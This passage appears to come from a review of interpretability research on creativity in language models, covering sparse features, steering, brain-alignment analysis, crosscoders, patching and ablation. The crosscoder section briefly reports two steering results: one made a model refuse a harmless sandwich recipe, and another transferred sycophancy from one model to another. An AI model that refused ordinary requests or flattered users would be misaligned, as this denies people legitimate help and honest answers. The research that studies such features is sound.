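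The penalty can also lead the autoencoder to combine originality and drama in one feature. Suppose one feature points along (1, 0) for originality, another along (0, 1) for drama, and a third along (0.6, 0.8) for both together. The activation (3, 4) can be written as 3 units of originality plus 4 of drama, with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 units of the combined feature, with a penalty of 5λ. If most training texts are either both original and dramatic or neither, the penalty favors learning the combined feature. Interpretable features therefore may not separate the qualities that a creativity researcher would.

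A feature can also miss cases it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected texts that activated a feature in Gemma 2 2B, had GPT-4.1-mini write similar ones, and checked whether the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human annotators rated 79 percent of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent of real examples, so poor imitations do not explain the misses. Autoencoders with more features did worse on average. A feature that seems to represent surprising endings may respond to only some of them.

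Evaluations cited in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) found that sparse features do not consistently beat simple linear methods at detecting a known property. Sparse features are more useful when a researcher does not know what to look for, or wants to find out what a contrast vector contains. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder on many differences between positive and negative examples, then steers with each learned direction to interpret it. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses features to remove irrelevant signals from a vector and add relevant ones that the examples failed to cover. Either method might show how much of the vector from Olson and colleagues represents drama. Both methods work within a single model, whereas crosscoders learn a shared set of features for two models.

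### Metaphor representations

Metaphor is narrower than creativity and easier to label. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, October 2026) studied it in seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The models had to label short sentences, such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry", as literal or metaphorical.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations at the full stop separated fairly cleanly into literal and metaphorical groups at layer 11, when plotted along their two main directions of variation. This is only an association, so Li and colleagues looked for causal evidence using patching. They copied activations between the model's runs on the two sentences, one layer and token at a time, and measured how the model's preferred label changed. Patching had the largest effects at the word that differed, the final token of the prompt, and the end of the sentence, including the full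 stop. The full stop is the most interesting of these because it is the same token in both sentences, so the difference in its activations must come from the words before it.

They also compared steering Llama 3.1 8B with the contrast vector and with the weights of a logistic probe trained on the same activations. On a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a full switch of label in the model's answer, steering adjective sentences from literal to metaphorical had an effect of 0.47 with the contrast vector and 0.05 with the probe, even though the probe's weights were the best direction for sorting sentences. A contrast vector built from sentences with metaphorical nouns, such as "The breeze is ice", had an effect of 0.67 on the adjective sentences, so its effect transferred from one kind of metaphor to another.

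Steering worked less well on free text. The models had to explain an adjective in a sentence, and Qwen 2.5 72B judged whether the explanation was literal or metaphorical. With the contrast vector multiplied by five, Llama 3.1 8B switched from literal to metaphorical in 44 percent of cases but from metaphorical to literal in only 3 percent. Across the seven models, steering toward metaphor succeeded in 26 to 52 percent of cases.

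Li and colleagues also trained a more complex method to find a small set of directions that controls the label. For Llama 3.1 8B, it corrected 71 percent of wrong labels, compared with 54 percent for the contrast vector, but it switched only 34 percent of the literal explanations. A method's success at changing one-word answers therefore does not reliably predict its effect on longer text.

The judge could count a switched explanation as a success even if it was a poor one. Llama first explained "icy" pavement as "extremely cold and slippery" and, after steering, as "extremely cold and unfriendly". This counted as a success, although "unfriendly" does not make sense for a pavement. The training examples were also familiar metaphors, such as a warm welcome. These results are causal evidence that the models represent the difference between literal and metaphorical meaning, but they are not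 evidence about how a model comes up with a new metaphor.

### Features in generated books

In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026) searched for sparse features in a model that writes fiction. They fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 on about 6,000 public-domain books to plan a book before writing its chapters. Their sparse autoencoder has 82,944 features, of which 64 can be active at each token.

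The search began with correlations. A language model read 3,600 generated texts and proposed labels for recurring patterns, which the researchers reduced to 1,632. It then marked the words that expressed each label, and the researchers looked for features that were active near those words. After renaming the candidates according to the passages that activated them, they tested each one on pairs of possible next words, such as "danger" and "comfort". The support score is the amount by which removing the feature reduces the model's preference for the word that fits the feature's name. They kept six patterns:

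| Pattern | Tests | Mean support score | Tests with the expected effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Investigation of a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny investigation | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory prose | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

A score of 0.847 means the feature multiplies the odds in favour of the expected word by about 2.3. A score of 0.016 changes the odds by less than 2 percent, and the uncanny feature had the expected effect in fewer than half of its tests. So the evidence is fairly strong for two of the six patterns, modest for two and close to nil for the other two. Even the strong results probably overstate the effects, because the researchers computed them on candidates that had already passed a causal test.

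The word tests measure causal effects, but only on the next word. They do not show that removing the conflict feature would make a whole story calmer, or that adding it would make a story better. The two strongest features concern conflict and threat, qualities that the prompt pairs of Olson and colleagues fail to separate from creativity. Finding prominent drama features in a fiction model makes it more plausible that a contrast between exciting and dull stories would pick up drama, although Llama 3 8B may represent drama differently.

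The study's analysis of planning is descriptive. While writing a chapter, the model directed about half of its attention to earlier parts of the text, including its plan. Zierstek and colleagues conclude that the plan remained active throughout, but attention shows only where the heads read from, not whether changing the plan would change the chapter. The model's first chapters followed the book plan only loosely, with a score of 39 percent for original fiction. Swapping the plans of two books halfway through would directly test whether the plan affects the text.

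### Correlated features and causal features

A feature can accompany a behaviour without producing it. Suppose two numbers in the activations are always equal, but only the second affects the output. A probe that reads the first number will predict the output perfectly, but changing that number won't affect the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) uses this example and measures how far such predictions differ from real effects.

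They tested sparse features in GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and doing arithmetic. For each feature, a probe estimated how the log-probability of the answer rose with the feature across ordinary prompts. They compared this with the effect of actually changing the activations, which one can approximate as

effect ≈ average of Δ(h) · ∇F(h)

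Here Δ(h) is the change to the activations h, F is the log-probability of the answer, and the gradient ∇F(h) measures how sensitive F is to each number in h. Computing the gradient for a prompt takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

The median effect was only 2.8 to 4.6 percent of the probe's estimate, depending on the model. When removing a single feature had an effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent. The probe did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. Many features were active only at earlier tokens, and the probe read only the last token.

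In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature with the highest discovery score barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd changed the activations much less but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so this feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

Correlated features are one reason for such gaps. Another is that a model's response can be nonlinear, so the trend across many prompts differs from the effect of a small change to any one of them. The gradient predicted the effects of small changes very well, but when steering reached five times a feature's highest observed activation, most predictions were off by more than half. Strong creativity steering may well fall in this range, so researchers should test the strength they intend to use. None of the eleven tasks was a creative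 one, and the size of the gap for originality is unknown.

Removing a feature can also make it look less important than it is. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues removed features that respond to a single word and its variants, because it is clear which word each one should affect. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across five models, this lowered the matching word's score significantly more than removing comparable features did, but the average effect was often small. For ordinary nouns, it reduced the odds of the word by about 6 percent.

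Other features can compensate for a missing one. With LlamaScope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama models, the word stayed within twice its previous rank in 96 to 98 percent of cases, compared with 62 to 71 percent with GemmaScope on Gemma 2 models. These figures come from different language models as well as different autoencoders. Cho and colleagues also tested a single model, Gemma 3 1B, with two sets of autoencoders, and the figures were 91 and 68 percent. Whether a feature seems necessary therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's training.

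The effect of removing a feature also depends on its layer. In the Gemma models compared by depth, removing a feature in a late layer had a much larger direct effect on the word's score, while removing one in an early layer disrupted the following layers more. A study that measures only the next word could therefore miss the influence of early features on a story.

A feature that is active whenever a model compares time to a river may only be responding to the word "river" after the model has written it. To test convincingly whether this feature leads the model to choose the metaphor, researchers would have to remove the feature before the word appears, sample many complete answers, and compare the share that use the river metaphor with the share after removing other features of similar strength. Repeating the test with a second autoencoder would show whether the result depends on the first.

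## Comparing the internal representations of different models

A contrast vector, a probe or a sparse feature describes one model. To explain why one model is more inventive than another, researchers have to compare activations across models, but layer 10 of one model has no fixed counterpart in another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and Qwen3 8B has 36, so their tenth layers are at different relative depths. The numbers within a layer's activation vector don't correspond either, because training starts from random weights and nothing makes two models use the same position for the same purpose.

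Suppose one model represents "brick" as (3, 0) and "stone" as (2, 1), while another represents them as (0, 3) and (1, 2). The words are about 1.4 apart in both models, because the second model has the same arrangement with the two numbers swapped. Subtracting the second model's "brick" from the first's gives (3, −3), a large difference that reflects only the order of the numbers.

Creativity research has run into this obstacle. Probes that Banerjee and colleagues trained on Llama 8B's creative solutions to programming problems did not make Qwen-Coder 7B's programs more divergent, but probes trained on Qwen-Coder's own solutions did. Researchers can avoid the obstacle by comparing the distances between representations instead of their coordinates, by learning a common set of features for both models, or by comparing only models derived from the same weights.

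### Distances between objects

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems arrange the same items. Within each system, it measures the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of items, often as 1 minus the correlation between the vectors. It then checks whether ranking the pairs by distance gives the same order in both systems.

For example, one model might place brick and stone 0.3 apart, brick and kite 0.6 apart, and stone and kite 0.8 apart, while another has distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 for the same pairs. The rank correlation is

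ρ = 1 − 6 Σ D(i)² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and D(i) is the difference between the two ranks of pair i. Both models rank the pairs identically, so every D is zero and ρ is 1. If the second model's distances were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, ρ would be 0.5. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, since random distances would give a perfect match one time in six. With 23 objects there are 253 pairs.

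RSA uses only distances within each system, so it can compare systems whose vectors have different lengths, including a model and a brain. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models of 270 million to 72 billion parameters with brain scans of 170 people doing the Alternative Uses Test (AUT). The same people also did a control task, naming a typical property of each object. In the AUT, one person suggested using a kite as paper to write on, and in the control task they called it rectangular. Each person saw about half of the 46 objects in each task.

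The models received the same instructions as the people. For each person, Ismayilzada and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between distances in the scans and distances in a model's activations. They calculated it for the default mode and frontoparietal networks, which earlier research links to creative thinking, and for the somatomotor network, which handles movement and served as a control. Because brain scans are noisy, the researchers divided each correlation by a ceiling, the correlation between that person's distances and the average distances of everyone else. A raw correlation of 0.04 with a ceiling of 0.10 would give an alignment score of 0.40.

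In the default mode network, alignment correlated with model size (0.55) and with the originality of the model's own AUT answers, as rated by Gemini 3 Flash (0.52). Both correlations use activations on the prompt, before the model had written anything. The correlation with size uses the last token and the one with originality uses an average over all tokens, and each was weaker with the other choice. Both also weakened once the models had written their answers.

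The result for size is more robust than the result for originality. It also holds within single model families, with correlations of 0.90 across five Gemma 3 models and 0.89 across six Qwen2.5 models. The result for originality depends heavily on the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, and the correlation falls to 0.40 without it. The rank correlation with originality is only 0.26, which is not significant. In the frontoparietal network, the correlation with originality is 0.46, but its 95 percent interval runs from −0.06 to 0.77. Size has no clear effect in that network.

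With the control task, the correlation between model size and alignment in the default mode network was 0.09 at the last token and 0.22 averaged over tokens, and neither was significant. In the somatomotor network, seven of eight correlations were not significant and the eighth was negative. Ismayilzada and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to a creative task combined with a brain network involved in creativity.

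That conclusion requires the correlations in the two tasks to differ, and a significant result in only one task does not show that they do. If we treat 0.55 and 0.09 as independent correlations across 24 models, the difference between them has a p-value of about 0.09. A test that accounted for the shared models might be more sensitive. The alignment scores themselves were similar in the two tasks. At the last token of the prompt, the median was 0.44 for the AUT and 0.34 for the control task. Half of the models scored higher on the AUT, and half scored higher on the control task.

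### Creativity training and reasoning training

Ismayilzada and colleagues then split the human answers at a mean creativity rating of 2 out of 5 and measured alignment separately for the scans behind each group. They compared several versions of Llama 3.1 8B, including one trained on human preferences for novelty, surprise, diversity and quality, and one fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. The scores below come from the last token after the model had answered, with 95 percent intervals in brackets:

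| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Alignment, more creative answers | Alignment, less creative answers | Median length of the model's answers (words) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard Instruct | 0.11 (−0.10 to 0.42) | 0.33 (0.16 to 0.49) | 261 |
| Creativity-trained | 0.28 (−0.05 to 0.50) | 0.08 (−0.26 to 0.30) | 28 |
| Reasoning-trained | −0.09 (−0.36 to 0.17) | 0.17 (−0.25 to 0.43) | 852 |

The creativity-trained model was closer to the brain activity behind more creative answers, and the reasoning-trained model was closer to the activity behind less creative ones, but all four intervals for these two models include zero. The reasoning-trained model's score for more creative answers also depends on the threshold used to split the ratings. It was 0.03 with a threshold of 1.75 and −0.49 with a threshold of 2.25. A Qwen model trained on the same kind of reasoning scored 0.34 on the more creative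 answers, so the negative alignment did not appear in a second model family.

Answer length is another possible explanation. The reasoning-trained model typically wrote 30 times as many words as the creativity-trained one, so the activations at the end of their answers came after very different texts. Length did not correlate significantly with alignment across all the models, but it could still have an effect when two models differ this much in length.

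### What similar geometry shows

Each model's alignment score comes from whichever of its layers matched the brain best. The highest of 32 noisy scores will usually be positive even if no layer matches. To measure this bias, Ismayilzada and colleagues chose the best layer using four fifths of the people and scored it on the rest. The scores fell by a median of 33 percent. Gemma 3 270M dropped from 0.278 to 0.011, while Qwen2.5 72B only dropped from 0.565 to 0.557. The correlation between alignment and model size was still 0.56, because the bias had mostly inflated the small models' scores.

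The best layer was most often an early layer when the researchers used the last token of the prompt, but most often one of the final layers when they averaged over tokens. The best layer therefore does not show where in the network creative thinking happens either.

Even a large, unbiased alignment score would not show that a model and a person use the same process. A model that recalls published uses for objects and a person who invents new ones could both represent a brick as more like a stone than like a kite, so their distances would match. The correlations with size and originality also come from the prompt, so they may reflect how well a model understands the objects and the instructions, which larger models tend to do better. Ismayilzada and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and do not explain the mechanism.

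### Shared and exclusive features

RSA gives one number for a whole set of items, so it cannot identify what differs between two models. A crosscoder can suggest candidates. It extends the sparse autoencoder to two models, A and B, which read the same text. The crosscoder turns both sets of activations into a single list of feature activations f, then rebuilds each model's activations with separate directions:

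x̂_A = Σ f(i) d_A(i) + b_A

x̂_B = Σ f(i) d_B(i) + b_B

The relative length of a feature's two directions indicates which model uses it:

R(i) = ‖d_A(i)‖ / (‖d_A(i)‖ + ‖d_B(i)‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature matters equally in both models, and a value near 1 means it is nearly exclusive to model A. Looking for internal differences between models in this way is called model diffing, and most of this work has compared a base model with its fine-tuned version.

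Minder, Dumas and colleagues found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that some apparently exclusive features are products of the crosscoder's training. The original method penalises the length of a feature's direction in each model. Suppose that fine-tuning strengthens a feature from 0.1 to 1, and the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length. Keeping the base model's direction adds 0.03 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the reconstruction error. Training therefore drops the direction, and the feature looks new although the base model already had it. A feature may also look new because the base model represents the same concept through a different combination of features.

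To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues checked how well each supposedly exclusive feature helped to reconstruct the base model's activations. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, instead of penalising length, largely avoided the problem. This matters for creativity because Fortier and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly strengthens preferences the base model already has, and the original kind of crosscoder could make such a preference look new.

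*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) used crosscoders to compare models with different architectures for the first time. It compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers matched up stretches of text before training the crosscoders on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the middle layers. Their version of the crosscoder reserves some features for each model in advance, because ordinary training favours shared features.

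With the crosscoder, the researchers found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with either feature changed its own model's answers on 30 test prompts but had almost no effect on the other model. The researchers also found an unexpected feature for copyright refusals in gpt-oss-20b. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

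To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, transferred each feature through the map, and steered both models. A language model rated how similar the effects were. All the political features received the top score for exclusivity. This means the other model has no matching direction that a linear map can find, but it may still represent the concept.

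The method is better at suggesting differences than at confirming them. Most of the features it marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Across three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the Communist Party feature appeared in all three, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared in two.

No crosscoder study appears to have targeted creativity. Such a study would need to train its crosscoder on text with more creative writing than the mix of web pages and chatbot conversations that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Even then, a crosscoder compares two models' activations on the same text, so it can reveal differences in how they represent a river metaphor but not in how often each would write one. Two models could share every feature involved and still differ greatly in how varied their outputs are.

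The shared features may also be useful for transferring directions between models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) from Llama, used the shared features to translate it into Qwen's coordinates, and produced similar behaviour in Qwen. Researchers could try the same with a creativity direction, which would avoid the failure that Banerjee and colleagues saw with probes.

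### Patching between checkpoints

The standard, creativity-trained and reasoning-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B in the brain study all come from the same base model. Fine-tuning usually changes the base model's weights only slightly, so a given position in the residual stream tends to keep its role. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's activations directly from another's, as *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) does. They can also patch activations from one model into another, which provides causal evidence.

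Patching usually copies activations between two prompts in one model. In the version for two models that *Weight Patching* (2026) describes, the prompt stays the same and the model changes. One runs the donor model on the prompt, stores its activations at a chosen layer and set of tokens, and inserts them into the recipient model's run on the same prompt. If S is the behaviour being measured, the share of the difference that the patch transfers is

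share = (S of patched model − S of recipient) / (S of donor − S of recipient)

For instance, if the donor's answers have a diversity of 0.50, the recipient's 0.20 and the patched model's 0.35, the patch has transferred half the difference.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used this method to study why post-training made models worse at telling whether people or AI systems had written German texts. Sensitivity, the measure of this ability, is 0 for guessing and negative when a model ranks the texts the wrong way round. For summaries of textbook chapters, the sensitivity of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 fell from 0.43 to −0.04 during supervised fine-tuning. Copying the base model's layer 16 activations for the summary into the fine-tuned model had little effect, but copying those for the question that followed raised sensitivity to 0.41, recovering 96 percent of the loss.

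By layer 16, the change was in how the model used the summary to answer, not in how it represented the summary. In Apertus, though, activations on the summary carried part of the difference at earlier layers, which patching only at layer 16 would have missed. A study of creativity would therefore have to test many layers.

Which tokens carry a change also depends on the behaviour. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 behaviours each. They then swapped the stored keys and values between the original and fine-tuned models. These are the vectors through which attention reads earlier tokens. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred to the original model, often through a few tokens of the system prompt and chat formatting, but skills such as extracting data records mostly did not.

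Low output diversity might work like a habit that certain phrases trigger. Fortier and colleagues found that a short assistant-like phrase was enough to make base models converge on one metaphor for time. A direct test would be to copy a base model's stored keys and values for the prompt into its post-trained version, then measure the diversity of many sampled metaphors. The measurement would need a check for broken text, because some of Loos and Eberle's patches produced repetition loops in 17 to 41 percent of answers.

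### When shared ancestry is not enough

Models that descend from the same weights may not have matching activations. Laubrock measured how similarly the activations of base and post-trained models arranged the same texts, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation. Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus scored 0.97 or higher on the tokens of the text, but Gemma 3 scored as low as 0.42 in some layers. The measure tends to give scores that are too high with only 238 texts, so even scores near 1 are weak evidence of a match.

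Patched models can also behave unlike either of the models they combine. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned Apertus model's activations for the question into the base model, sensitivity fell to −0.42, far below the fine-tuned model's −0.04. By this measure, patching transferred 181 percent of the difference between the two models, which makes no sense as a share. On a control task that fine-tuning had barely affected, hybrids built from layers of the two Apertus models stayed within 0.02 of the original models' range. But this control may understate the effect of small disturbances, because the models did well on the task and such disturbances matter more when a model is close to guessing.

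A related problem is that the later layers of a fine-tuned model may depend on changes in its earlier layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested this by combining the early layers of either model with the late layers of either model. At the first token where the base and fine-tuned models disagreed, Zhou measured how much the fine-tuned late layers favoured the fine-tuned model's choice, compared with the base model's late layers. The quantity of interest is

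interaction = effect with fine-tuned early layers − effect with base early layers

The late layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics version of Llama 3.1 8B, had about the same effect on mathematics prompts whether they received activations from their own model's early layers or the base model's (3.28 and 3.43), so the interaction was close to zero. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average effect of the instruction-tuned models' late layers fell by more than two thirds, from 2.44 with their own early layers to 0.76 with the base model's. Rotating the activations to align the two models barely changed this result, so mismatched coordinates are an unlikely cause.

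A failed patch is therefore weak evidence that a layer is unimportant, because the layer may matter only in combination with earlier ones. Zhou recommends reporting the effect with both kinds of early layers. A patch can also fail because it uses the wrong directions. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), patching the directions the researchers expected to carry a fine-tuned skill raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 percent. Patching 16 directions chosen from the difference between the models recovered over 90 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance.

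Patching activations from one model into another can itself cause disruption, and a control patch helps to separate this from the effect of interest. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares each patch from a different arithmetic problem with a patch from the same problem, both taken from the other checkpoint, and counts only the difference as an effect. For creativity, the equivalent would be to compare patches from a prompt for an original story with patches from a prompt for a conventional one.

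Patching also requires both models to receive the same tokens. Chat models normally receive special formatting that base models do not, so both need the same plain prompt. Once the models start writing, their stories diverge within a few words and their token positions no longer correspond. To avoid this, researchers can patch only the prompt or give both models the same partly written story.

### Restoring the base model's layers

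The closest test of this kind for creative diversity swaps weights instead of activations. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) replaced a block of layers in a post-trained model with the same layers from its base model. To choose the block, the researchers asked for random digits and letters within a given range, such as a number from 0 to 5. They picked the block that gave the most even spread of valid answers while keeping the probability of a valid answer to at least 90 percent of its original level.

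The chosen blocks were layers 12 to 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, 12 to 27 in Qwen2.5 7B and 17 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B, with layers numbered from zero. The researchers then sampled 32 poems, stories or jokes for each of 300 prompts. They report that diversity was substantially higher and quality was still high in all three model families. This is causal evidence that the post-trained weights in these blocks help make the models' creative writing less diverse.

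Zhang and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity appears to be localised to specific layers, but their results only weakly support this. The block in Qwen covers 16 of the model's 28 layers, including the last. On the random-choice task, restoring more layers steadily increased diversity, as one would expect if the cause were spread across many layers. Some of the gain could also be noise from mismatched layers. Adding random changes of the same size to the same layers, and comparing diversity at equal quality, would show how much of the gain depends on the base model's own weights. The same comparison would be possible with the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

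## Switching off components to test what creative writing depends on

Patching inserts activations from another run or another model, whereas ablation removes a component's contribution to the residual stream by replacing it with a constant. Researchers then measure how the output changes. If a model's stories become less creative without a particular attention head, they depended on that head in some way. Ablation needs only one model, so it avoids the mismatched coordinates that complicate comparisons between models, but its results depend on the choice of constant.

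Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) used ablation to study a suspected link between creative writing and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. They conclude in *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* that some of the same internal computations contribute to both.

### Zero and mean ablation

If c(x) is the vector that a component adds on prompt x, ablation changes the residual stream h to

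h′ = h − c(x) + r

Zero ablation sets r to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over n reference prompts:

r = c̄ = (1/n) Σ c(x(i))

The effect of the component on a score is the score without ablation minus the score with it.

Most components add some constant amount whatever the prompt, and later layers have learned to work with it. Suppose a head adds (5.5, 1.5) on one prompt and (4.5, 0.5) on another, so that its mean is (5, 1). On the first prompt, zero ablation moves the residual stream by 5.7 and mean ablation moves it by only 0.7. In general, the average squared shift from a replacement r is

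average ‖c(x) − r‖² = average ‖c(x) − c̄‖² + ‖c̄ − r‖²

which is smallest when r is the mean. Mean ablation removes what the component adds for a particular prompt and keeps the constant part. Zero ablation removes both, and later components may then receive inputs unlike any they received in training. If they fail as a result, an irrelevant component looks important. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports a practical consequence: when the researchers reduced a model to the components that a task needs, they had to keep more of them under zero ablation to maintain good performance.

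Replacing a head's output with its mean can also mislead. If a head adds (3, 0) in fiction and (−3, 0) in factual text, its mean is (0, 0), a value it never produces. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, use "spoofing" to mean the false information that a replacement value can give the rest of the network. They replace the component's output with the constant that leaves the model performing best. Any further damage from zero or mean ablation comes from the replacement value, not from losing the component's information.

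The choice of reference prompts also matters for creativity research, because the mean must cover both kinds of text to remove the "fiction" signal. If the mean in this example came from stories alone, it would be (3, 0), and the ablated head would still signal "fiction" on every prompt.

### Earlier evidence from outputs

Researchers can look for a link between creativity and hallucination by having a model answer from different intermediate layers, as if the network ended there, and comparing the answers. A technique called Layer-Skip keeps these early answers meaningful. The researchers check each answer for accuracy and variety, then class it as creative or hallucinated. If every answer must be one or the other, a layer with more hallucinations has fewer creative answers by definition. The method also compares whole layers, so it does not identify particular attention heads.

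Banerjee and colleagues instead measured creativity before and after applying methods meant to reduce hallucination. They tested five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on programming problems, and three of the smaller ones on CS4, a benchmark in which a model revises a story to satisfy a list of constraints.

In Chain of Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check the draft, answers them and revises. The method raised divergent creativity in most models. On the programming problems, the gain reached about 12.5 percent for Llama 1B and was 2 to 4 percent for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder 7B. On the stories, both Llama models gained 5 to 8 percent. The researchers also tried retrieving relevant documents for the model to read, but only on the programming problems, where it had no consistent effect.

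Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) mostly lowered divergent creativity, by up to 2.5 percent on the programming problems and by 2 to 8 percent on the stories. DoLa compares the final layer's probabilities q with those that an earlier layer would give:

score(token) = ln q(final) − ln q(early)

If one token has a probability of 0.40 at both layers and another rises from 0.10 to 0.30, their scores are 0 and 1.1. DoLa therefore makes the second token three times as probable as the first, even though the final layer gave the first a higher probability.

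Two methods meant to reduce factual errors therefore moved creativity in opposite directions, which counts against a simple trade-off between accuracy and creativity. However, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure factual errors, so it is unclear how much either method reduced them in these tasks. Their diversity score for stories also multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences. This score tends to fall as texts get longer, and a revised story may differ in length from its draft.

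They suspected that DoLa suppresses creativity by subtracting the word predictions of early layers, the layers from which their probes best predicted creativity. Their follow-up amplified five layers and suppressed five others in the same way, by adding and subtracting their word predictions. This left the layers' contributions to the residual stream unchanged, so it does not show which parts of the network creative output depends on.

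### The search for ten components

Glazer and colleagues ran that test on the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each component was one attention head or a quarter of an MLP block. They scored the effect of ablation on two writing tasks.

The first task gives the model three cue words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and asks for a creative story of at most five sentences that avoids the most obvious plot. The score, called surprise, measures how far the meaning moves from each sentence to the next. For a story of n sentences,

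surprise = [2/(n − 1)] × Σ distance(sentence i, sentence i − 1)

If the four steps in a five-sentence story have distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, the surprise is 0.05, close to Llama's usual average of 0.051.

The other task was CS4, which has 500 prompts with 7 to 39 constraints each. For one prompt, the story had to be about two characters trying to preserve their relationship as they age, and had to include a small coastal town, flashbacks to their youth and a meaningful scene in a café. GPT-4 judged the results.

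Glazer and colleagues ranked the components on each benchmark, combined the rankings and kept the top ten. They tested whether removing these components changed the model's accuracy on 2,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 2,000 real search queries from Natural Questions. For comparison, they made 200 random ablations. Removing some of the ten components improved accuracy more than the random ablations did. Without head 23 in layer 11, for example, Llama correctly identified the slug-like gangster in Star Wars as Jabba the Hutt instead of Greedo.

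General damage to the models does not explain the results. After ablation, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 0.2 percent in Qwen and 0.3 percent in Llama on a standard set of Wikipedia articles. Each ablated model's stories were also not substantially less predictable to the other model.

### Selection by chance

Llama has 1,024 attention heads and 128 quarter blocks, for 1,152 candidates in total, and Qwen has 896. Word choice is partly random when the models generate stories, so the average surprise score changes between two batches even if an ablation does nothing. If no ablation affected Llama's score, about 58 candidates would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The largest measured effect would average about 3.3 standard errors and the tenth largest about 2.4, so ten components would appear to affect creativity. A standard correction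 for 1,152 tests requires an effect of about 3.9 standard errors.

If the component rankings from two benchmarks were both noise, the two top-58 lists would have about three components in common, so a much larger overlap would be good evidence of a real effect.

Some evidence suggests the selection was not pure noise. The paper gives examples of corrected answers for nine components, four in Llama and five in Qwen. Five of the nine are quarter MLP blocks, although only about one candidate in eight or nine is a quarter block. A random draw would include that many about once in 500 tries. But a quarter block contains thousands of hidden units, so removing one may disturb the model more than removing a head does. If Glazer and colleagues drew their 200 random ablations evenly from all candidates, nearly nine in ten would have removed a head, so they would not be a fair baseline for the quarter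 blocks.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes how such errors arise more widely. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. The paper reports that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing every finding against explicit alternatives.

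A suitable test of the claim that the ten components support creativity would be to remove each one again, collect stories for new cue words, and compare the drop in creativity with the drop from removing other components of the same type. Effects that were only noise would disappear on average, and real effects would usually shrink, because selecting the largest measurements favours those inflated by chance.

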